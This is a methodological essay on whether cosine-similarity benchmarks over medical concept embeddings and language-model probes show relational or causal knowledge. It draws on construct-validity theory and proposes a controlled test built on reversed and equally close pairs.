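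The wording of a statement can still affect the result. BERT's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80 per cent when the statement said that a country "has its governmental seat in" a city, although other models showed no such drop. Adapting BEAR to causes would also take some work, because its relations allow only one correct answer per question and a disease often has several effects.

A more basic concern is that the correct answer may simply be the one most associated with the subject. Kampala is surely closer to Uganda than Thimphu is, whatever the question. Ravichander and colleagues had included a control for this. They asked BERT to complete sentences such as "A robin is a …" with one of nine categories, then removed the relation and left only "robin …". They also picked the category with the highest cosine in word2vec. These are the results for 576 words:

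| Method | Singular ("A robin is a …") | Plural ("Robins are …") |
|---|---|---|
| Most common category | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| BERT, relation removed | 30.6% | 39.8% |
| Closest category in word2vec | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| BERT, relation included | 67.5% | 44.1% |

Including the relation more than doubled BERT's score in the singular, so the relation clearly affected its answers. But closeness alone came within seven points of that score and outscored BERT in the plural, where BERT's completions included "robins are flowers". BERT dates from 2018 and newer models are far more capable, but the same two controls would make their scores easier to interpret.

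#### Cosine with the relation included

BEAR is slow because the model has to process every combination of question and answer. Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Cosine Similarity as Logits?*, propose a faster probe called DEER, which works as follows:

1. Give the model eight example triples followed by an unfinished one, such as "(deer, hypernym," where a hypernym is a broader category.
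2. Save the vector from which the model would predict the next word. This is the query vector.
3. For each possible answer, give the model its name and description and ask for a summary in one word. Save the vector from which it would predict that word.
4. Rank the answers by the cosine between their vectors and the query vector.

If the model would continue the triple with something like "mammal", the query vector should be close to the vector for "mammal".

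On a version of WordNet with 93,003 questions and 40,943 possible answers, BEAR would have to process 3.8 billion statements. DEER needs only 133,946 texts, one per question and one per answer, and comparing the resulting vectors takes little time. It finished in 16 minutes with a small model, GPT-2. Jinno and colleagues estimate that BEAR would have taken 330 days. (The rate they measured, 274 seconds per question, implies about 295.)

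They then checked whether DEER ranked the correct answers in about the same places as the older probes did. The table gives the correlations between the logarithms of the ranks for four sizes of the language model OPT:

| Parameters | With LAMA | With BEAR |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.496 | 0.138 |
| 350 million | 0.496 | 0.170 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.737 | 0.483 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.804 | 0.642 |

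Agreement is good for the largest model, but the comparison with LAMA favours agreement because LAMA and DEER used the same query vector. Even so, the correct answer ranked first in 22 per cent of cases with LAMA and in 9 per cent with DEER. On four relations from BEAR's dataset, the correlations between the ordinary ranks were only 0.09 to 0.36.

Some of the disagreement may come from BEAR's tendency to rank long names lower. The correlation between length and rank was 0.484 or 0.609 (the article gives both), while DEER showed no such tendency. But DEER, unlike the other tests, may help a model work out facts it hadn't learned, because it describes the answers.

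DEER's final step is an ordinary cosine, but the objections about direction and the missing relation don't apply to it. The queries "jellyfish sting, causes" and "Irukandji syndrome, causes" produce different vectors, so swapping the two concepts can change the score. Replacing "causes" with "treats" can also change it. The main fault in the cosine bootstrap test is therefore leaving out the relation, more than using a cosine.

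Including the relation in the text doesn't guarantee that it has much influence on the vector, though. Jinno and colleagues tried three alternative query prompts that, as printed, contain an entity's name and description but no relation. The correct answer was still among the top 100 in 27 to 34 per cent of cases. If those really were the queries, closeness to the head was enough for many of DEER's top-100 successes. But the prompts look more like the ones for possible answers, so the captions may be wrong. Running DEER with the relation deliberately removed would show how much its results depend on the relation.

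### A test for causes

A better test of causal knowledge would combine these controls. It's easiest to design for causes and effects that are both diseases, because the types then don't show which is which. One set of test pairs might be:

| Pair | Role |
|---|---|
| measles, encephalitis | true, since measles can cause inflammation of the brain |
| encephalitis, measles | the same pair reversed |
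| measles, rubella | same types and equal cosine, but neither causes the other |
| measles, viral disease | another relation, "is a kind of" |

Three of the pairs start with "measles", so a classifier couldn't distinguish them by recognising the head. The full procedure would be:

1. Collect about 400 true pairs. Leave out any that can run in both directions, as with insomnia and depression.
2. For each true pair, find the three wrong ones. The equally close pair should have the same semantic types and a cosine within, say, 0.01 of the true pair's. The pair with another relation should have the same types too.
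3. Ask medical experts to check the wrong pairs, because a causal link that is missing from a database may still be real.
4. Give every pair a causal score. A knowledge graph embedding can score the triple with "cause of", provided that neither the fact nor its inverse was in the training data. A language model can rate a statement. For cui2vec, one would train a small classifier on other pairs that share no concepts with the test.
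5. For each kind of wrong pair, compute how often the true pair scores higher, counting a tie as half.
6. Repeat this with a baseline that sees only the semantic types, and with others that see only the cosine, one of the two concepts or the letters in the names.

A random score would win half of the comparisons. The expected results for some methods follow from the design:

| Method | Against reversed pairs | Against equally close pairs | Against another relation |
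|---|---|---|---|
| Types only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cosine only | 50% | about 50% | could be anything |
| DistMult with "cause of" | 50% | can exceed 50% | can exceed 50% |
| Relational knowledge of causes | above 50% | above 50% | above 50% |

With 400 sets, random scoring would usually give a result between 45 and 55 per cent, or in a somewhat wider range if many pairs share a concept. A model's results should count as evidence of relational knowledge only if they clearly beat both chance and the best baseline in all three columns. An average could hide a failure, since a model with 50, 95 and 95 per cent would average 80 without any information about direction. A stricter summary is the share of sets in which the true pair beats all three wrong ones, which would be 25 per cent for random scoring.

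A score of 60 per cent would show that the vectors contain some information about causes, but it would be too low to justify using the model to decide which of two diseases caused the other.

Trained classifiers need two extra checks. A classifier might learn to recognise pairs like measles and rubella as varieties of the same thing and reject them, without learning anything about causes. One check is to leave one kind of wrong pair out of the training data and see whether the classifier still rejects it. The other is to retrain it with the causal labels shuffled among pairs of the same types, which should bring its score down to chance. If the classifier fails on the real labels, a different one might still succeed.

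Comparing two embeddings takes more care, because a wrong pair that matches the true pair's cosine in cui2vec may not match it in Snomed2Vec. One can either choose wrong pairs that match in both embeddings or choose them separately for each, but then the two embeddings are tested on different questions.

Relations such as "causative agent of", which link a chemical to a disorder, need different wrong pairs. Reversed pairs would be too easy, as they were for cities and countries. The most useful wrong pairs would combine a disorder with drugs that treat it, chosen to have the same cosine similarity to the disorder as the drugs that cause it.

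## When a proximity benchmark is valid evidence

A researcher who wants to know which diseases tend to occur in the same patients doesn't need to tell causes from effects, so cosine similarity may be the right measure. The same test can be good evidence that two diseases occur together but poor evidence that one causes the other.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) call an attribute such as proneness to anxiety a construct. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers infer it from behaviour it should affect. A test has construct validity to the degree that the evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of the attribute.

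"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating can use the test as it is. Calling it a test of anxiety is riskier, because it might instead measure how much students care about academic success. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Academic ambition ought to correlate with both social class and career aims, so these weak correlations are evidence against the idea that the test measures ambition.

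*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguished the two kinds of evidence in this example. Evidence is convergent if different methods of measuring the same property agree, and discriminant if the test agrees less well with measures of other properties.

A test can thus fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with three parts of a test of general mental alertness. These correlations provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

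The method of measurement also affects the scores. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association measure of courtesy, partly because that measure was unreliable. Someone who had only the ratings might conclude that courteous children are honest, but the raters may have given the children they liked high marks for everything.

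Beam and colleagues' benchmarks have the same weakness, because all of them use cosines. An embedding that places related concepts close together will tend to do well on causes, treatments and comorbidities alike. To find out whether the causal benchmark measures something specific to causes, one would need at least two relations and two methods. The second method could be a trained classifier tested on hard negatives. One would score many embeddings in all four ways and correlate the results. These invented numbers show what to look for:

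| Correlation of "causes, by cosine" with | If the cosine test measures causal knowledge | If it measures proximity |
|---|---|---|
| causes, by classifier | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| treatments, by cosine | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| treatments, by classifier | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Campbell and Fiske want the correlation in the top row to be substantial and higher than the other two. In the last column, the top correlation is no higher than the correlation with a different relation measured by a different method. The published results don't allow this comparison for causes, because Beam and colleagues used only one method, and Chang and colleagues reported separate causal results from both methods for only two models.

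### How often benchmarks come with such evidence

Many other benchmarks lack this evidence too. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the articles defined the property they set out to measure, but 48 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and even an argument that the tasks were realistic could count. About 35 per cent compared the benchmark with others for similar properties, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

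These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only language models, so medical embedding benchmarks might do better or worse. By the review's standards, Beam and colleagues' causal benchmark starts well because it uses named relations from a medical database, but there is a problem in how it gets from those relations to a score.

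In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for convergent and discriminant evidence. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight whose rankings were uninformative or unreliable, and correlated the rankings from the other 48. Rankings from reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings from knowledge benchmarks as they did with each other.

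One of their cases closely resembles the causal benchmark. BBQ is a set of questions about social bias. For example, a model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that it can't tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy may therefore measure reasoning more than bias, much as a causal pair can have a high cosine for reasons other than causation.

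The scoring method mattered too. The benchmarks used multiple choice, free answers compared with a fixed solution, or free answers judged by a language model. In a regression on the correlations between benchmarks, the coefficient for sharing a format was 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for sharing a concept.

Some benchmarks did pass. A model can refuse too few dangerous requests or too many harmless ones, and developers had designed separate benchmarks for the two failures. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, as one would expect if they differ in how cautious they are. Desai and colleagues also warn that a weak correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, because a concept such as safety may have several parts that need not correlate with each other.

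### Comorbidity

An embedding trained on patients' records is built from counts of how often diseases occur in the same patients, which is close to what comorbidity means. A high cosine between emphysema and bladder cancer is therefore a correct result on a benchmark that tests for comorbidity.

Elhussein and colleagues compared eleven disease embeddings, and their results provide a rough check. Six came from three language models, each used with and without the names of broader disease categories. Node2vec was trained on random walks along "is a" links between diseases, while GloVe and a retrained version of cui2vec were trained on co-occurrences in the UK Biobank. Another came from a graph attention network, a neural network that combines each disease's vector with those of its neighbours.

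Their own method, KEEP, uses both kinds of information. It starts from the node2vec vectors and then trains GloVe on the patients' records, with an added penalty of

λ × Σ |wᵢ − wᵢ⁰|²

where wᵢ⁰ is the starting vector of disease i, wᵢ is its current vector and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A disease that appears in few records therefore stays near its starting position, while more data can move a common one further.

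Elhussein and colleagues correlated each embedding's cosines with how often two diseases occurred in the same patient and, separately, with the diseases' Resnik similarity, a measure of closeness in the "is a" hierarchy. Resnik similarity is −log p, where p is the share of all concepts that fall under the narrowest category containing both diseases. It is 4.6 if that category contains 1 per cent of the concepts and 0.7 if it contains half of them.

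The table shows these two correlations, then each embedding's mean rank on the cosine test and on a set of clinical predictions. Lower ranks are better.

| Embedding | Co-occurrence | Hierarchy | Cosine test | Clinical prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 0.62 | 0.68 | 2.13 | 1.62 |
| cui2vec (retrained) | 0.55 | 0.37 | 2.63 | 4.00 |
| GloVe | 0.57 | 0.55 | 2.63 | 5.19 |
| Graph attention network | 0.31 | 0.43 | 5.88 | 7.88 |
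| BioGPT with category names | 0.36 | 0.67 | 6.13 | 5.88 |
| node2vec | 0.46 | 0.70 | 6.56 | 4.00 |
| ClinBERT | 0.18 | 0.40 | 6.75 | 10.19 |
| BioGPT | 0.25 | 0.48 | 7.43 | 4.12 |
| BioClinBERT | 0.13 | 0.40 | 7.63 | 5.88 |
| ClinBERT with category names | 0.21 | 0.51 | 8.50 | 9.44 |
| BioClinBERT with category names | 0.15 | 0.50 | 9.75 | 7.81 |

The cosine test ranks the embeddings in nearly the same order as their agreement with co-occurrence does (rank correlation 0.90), but its ranking has little correlation with their agreement with the hierarchy (0.19). So the test seems to measure mostly which diseases occur together, as a comorbidity test should. All three measures use cosines, which may inflate the 0.90. The 0.19 is more telling because it is low despite the shared method.

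The bigger worry is that the test may be circular. GloVe, cui2vec and KEEP were trained on UK Biobank data, and Elhussein and colleagues describe some of the known relationships in the test as "data-driven" without naming the data. If those relationships also came from the UK Biobank, the test partly checks whether an embedding has retained its training data.

For obesity, the three embeddings detected between 64 and 93 per cent of the known pairs, and the language models between 2 and 22 per cent. The language models may represent comorbidity badly, or they may not have been trained on the records that supplied the answers. Elhussein and colleagues suggest that the language models matched the British co-occurrences less well because they were trained on American intensive-care and Chinese healthcare data.

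Taking the known comorbidities from another country's records would remove most of the circularity. Training on half of the UK Biobank patients and testing on the other half would be easier but less strict. It would show that the embedding had learned more than chance patterns in its training sample, but it wouldn't rule out the effects of coding habits that both halves share. Someone who only wants a compact summary of one hospital's records can tolerate more circularity, because the summary is meant to reflect those records.

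### Lists that mix several relations

The KEEP test covers more than comorbidity, though. Its known pairs also include complications, synonyms and "child diseases", which are narrower forms of a disease. The published list has 13 child diseases, 2 complications and 26 comorbidities for asthma, and 4, 6 and 48 respectively for obesity.

Node2vec was trained only on "is a" links, yet it detected 61 per cent of the pairs for asthma, compared with 9 per cent for obesity. Asthma's list includes more subtypes of the disease itself than obesity's does, and many of asthma's comorbidities are probably other airway diseases, which are also close to it in the hierarchy. The 61 per cent is therefore weak evidence that node2vec captures which conditions tend to accompany asthma.

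The synonyms are doubtful too. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes are different diseases, but they share six of their seven synonyms, so those six can't be exact synonyms for both.

A separate detection rate for complications would have been more interesting, because a complication is usually an effect of the disease. A high rate still wouldn't have shown that KEEP encodes which of the two causes the other. Its graph contains only "is a" links, which Elhussein and colleagues list as a limitation, and the co-occurrence counts have no direction.

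KEEP's average rank on the cosine test is 1.19 in the text but 2.13 in the table, and the table's detection rates imply about 2.0. KEEP has the best average rank with any of these figures, but 1.19 would mean that it came first for almost every condition, and it was the outright winner for only four of the eight.

Agarwal and colleagues had mixed relations even more freely in their tests of Snomed2Vec. One set of known pairs contains every link between a disorder and a chemical, so a drug that causes a rash and a drug that treats it both count as correct. The table gives what they call statistical power for three sets of pairs, then scores for predicting all the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. Metapath2vec uses random walks that follow chosen types of link, here between diseases and drugs. Poincaré embeddings use a curved space that suits hierarchies.

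| | node2vec | metapath2vec | Poincaré | cui2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is a" links between disorders | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Other links between disorders | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| All links between disorders and chemicals | 0.81 | −0.32 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Predicting diagnoses | 0.394 | 0.336 | 0.420 | 0.395 |

The negative values can't be detection rates. They could be cosines or differences between two rates, but the article gives no formula that would produce them. This uncertainty also undermines the article's claim of a five- to sixfold improvement over cui2vec. The claim comes from ratios such as 0.90 to 0.15, which have no clear meaning if the numbers are cosines.

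The −0.32 is also odd because metapath2vec got the lowest score for links between disorders and chemicals, even though it was the only method whose walks specifically connected diseases with drugs. Either this training pushed linked drugs and diseases apart, or the score measures something else.

### Do higher scores go with better performance?

A benchmark can also be useful as a quick way to predict which embedding will work best in practice. This is separate from construct validity, since a comorbidity test might measure comorbidity perfectly and still be poor at predicting performance on another task.

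In Agarwal and colleagues' results, node2vec beat cui2vec by a wide margin on the similarity tests, but the two scored almost the same at predicting diagnoses (0.394 and 0.395). Poincaré embeddings predicted diagnoses best, although they had trailed node2vec on all three sets of similarity pairs. The similarity tests are somewhat unfair to Poincaré embeddings, because the cosine isn't the natural measure of closeness in a curved space.

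Elhussein and colleagues used their embeddings to predict seven complications in UK Biobank patients, such as kidney disease in people with type 2 diabetes, and readmission within 30 days in American emergency patients. The embeddings' mean ranks on the cosine test and on these predictions have a rank correlation of 0.57. KEEP comes first on both. GloVe is well ahead of node2vec on the cosine test but behind it on clinical prediction, perhaps because the hierarchy helps with diagnoses that are rare in the records. The graph attention network falls from fourth place on the cosine test to ninth on clinical prediction.

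With only eleven embeddings, a correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to almost 0.9. Removing KEEP lowers the correlation to 0.43, and among the six language-model embeddings it is only 0.17. So the cosine test helped somewhat in choosing between broad families of embeddings, but it helped little in choosing a language model.

#### Similarity and link prediction

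Cheng, Schlichtkrull and Emerson (2023), in *Are Embedded Potatoes Still Vegetables?*, tested six models trained on WordNet on how well they filled in a missing concept in a triple and how well their cosines matched the human ratings in SimLex-999. Models that were better at completing triples tended to match the human ratings less well (correlation −0.749). With only six models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so the negative sign is uncertain, but these results give no reason to think that one test could replace the other.

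Two of the models show how much they can differ. In WordNet, "potato" is under "solanaceous vegetable" (one from the nightshade family), which is under "vegetable".

| | TransE | DistMult |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of "potato" and "solanaceous vegetable" | 0.775 | −0.001 |
| Correct predictions of categories one step up | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Cosine of "potato" and "vegetable" | 0.547 | 0.639 |
| Correct predictions of categories two steps up | 2.2% | 10.1% |

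The percentages are averages over many concepts, not just "potato". The two models predicted a concept's immediate category equally well, although one put "potato" close to its category and the other put them at right angles. Both put "potato" fairly close to "vegetable", but they almost always failed to predict categories two steps up.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that link prediction is a poor test of whether a model captures meaning, but their results can equally be read as a warning against using similarity to test for relations. Similarity scores closely tracked performance on some other tasks, though. Calculated from the same results, their correlation was 0.83 with accuracy at labelling parts of speech and 0.71 with success at finding names in text. These figures also rest on six models, but they suggest that a proximity benchmark can be useful when the task depends on likeness between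 words.

#### Different vectors for the same sentence

Closeness between two vectors may also not show whether they contain the same information. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) took several vectors for each sentence from four language models, including the average of its token vectors and the vector of a special token that represents the whole sentence. They measured the cosine between these two and used a linear probe to test each on 216 linguistic tasks.

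In RoBERTa, the average vector and the marker vector were close, but their performance often differed greatly. On a task about whether a pronoun such as "themselves" matches its noun in number, the average scored 0.825 and the marker 0.345. In Electra, the two vectors were almost at right angles, yet they scored 0.977 and 0.937.

Nastase and Merlo tested whether the two Electra vectors contained the same information in different forms. They trained a network to recognise the phrase structure of 4,004 artificial sentences from one kind of vector, then gave it the other kind. The network still worked well, so the relevant information must have had much the same form in both.

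The vectors may be almost at right angles because all the averages share one large constant component and all the markers share another. These components would determine the cosine, but a trained network would ignore them. The anisotropy of such models makes this explanation plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

Nastase and Merlo compared two vectors for the same sentence, so their results don't directly concern pairs of concepts. They also left out models trained specifically to give similar sentences a high cosine. Their evidence is strongest against reading a low cosine as a sign that two vectors share little information.

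### A similarity measure that predicts an outcome

A geometric measure can still predict a particular outcome very well, as Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) found in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*.

A linear probe can sort texts into two classes, such as true and false statements. Each probe is a direction in the model's vector space, and a text's score is the dot product of its vector with that direction. Researchers often want to know whether a probe trained on one dataset will work on another. An obvious approach is to train a second probe on the new dataset and compute the cosine between the two directions.

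The trouble is that the ordinary cosine gives every dimension the same weight, even those in which the new data hardly vary. The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this. For two probes u and v, it is

uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the new data, a table of how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data.

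For example, the probe directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. Suppose the data have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the axes are uncorrelated. The Mahalanobis cosine is then (9 − 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8. The two probes rank most texts in a similar order because both give the same weight to the axis along which the texts differ most.

Ying and colleagues tested 24 datasets. They used half of each new dataset to train the second probe and estimate Σ, and measured the first probe's AUC on the other half. The table shows how much of the variation in AUC each measure explains in a linear fit.

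| Model and task | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, truthfulness | 98.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama 70B, gender | 97.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 70B, general language tasks | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Llama 8B, truthfulness | 93.5% | 53.0% |
| Qwen 7B, truthfulness | 99.4% | 65.6% |

The ordinary cosine was quite informative about gender but almost useless for the general language tasks, a difference nobody could have predicted from the formula alone.

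The Mahalanobis cosine works for a reason that one can derive. Let s be the distance between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If the classes are equally large and their scores follow normal distributions,

AUC = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the second probe is the best possible one and separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to

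s / √(4 + s²)

Both formulas rise with s and level off at high values, and these two bends nearly cancel. The result is almost a straight line with a slope of 1/√π, or about 0.56, near the centre:

| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.921 | 0.899 |
| 3 | 0.832 | 0.983 | 0.969 |

The derivation also predicts when the relationship should weaken, and Ying and colleagues checked these cases. Replacing the second probe with the difference between class averages reduced the explained variation from 98 to 79 per cent. In simulated data, unequal class sizes reduced it to 84 per cent, and classes that even the best probe could barely separate reduced it to 67 per cent.

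Computing the measure requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and anyone who has those can measure the AUC directly. The measure is therefore more useful for explaining why probes transfer than for saving work. It also compares probes, so the same weighting may not improve a test of medical concepts.

The same approach would still work for finding comorbidities with cosines. A researcher could choose an outcome in advance, such as how many pairs from another country's records appear among the closest 1,000. They could then compare the ordinary cosine with other measures on many embeddings and report where each one fails.

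### Wording the result

Beam and colleagues' detection rate of 0.46 supports a precise statement about cui2vec: 46 per cent of the listed causal pairs had a cosine above the 95th percentile of the random pairs used for comparison. To say that cui2vec "captures" 46 per cent of known causes goes further, because a reader will take it to mean that the embedding distinguishes them from other associations. Different results support different wording:

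| Result | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| Many causal pairs pass against random pairs of the same types | "Known causes and effects tend to be unusually close in this embedding." |
| Many comorbid pairs from independent records pass | "The embedding reflects which diseases tend to occur together." |
| Many pairs from a mixed list pass | "Diseases tend to be close to their synonyms, subtypes, complications or comorbidities, taken together." |
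| Few causal pairs pass | "Known causes and effects are seldom unusually close." This leaves open whether the embedding encodes causation in another way. |
| Causal pairs beat reversed pairs, equally close pairs and pairs with other relations, and the score beats simple baselines | "One can recover information about which disease causes which from this embedding." |
| Embeddings with higher cosine scores also do better on a clinical task | "Among the embeddings tested, the cosine score helped to predict performance on this task." |
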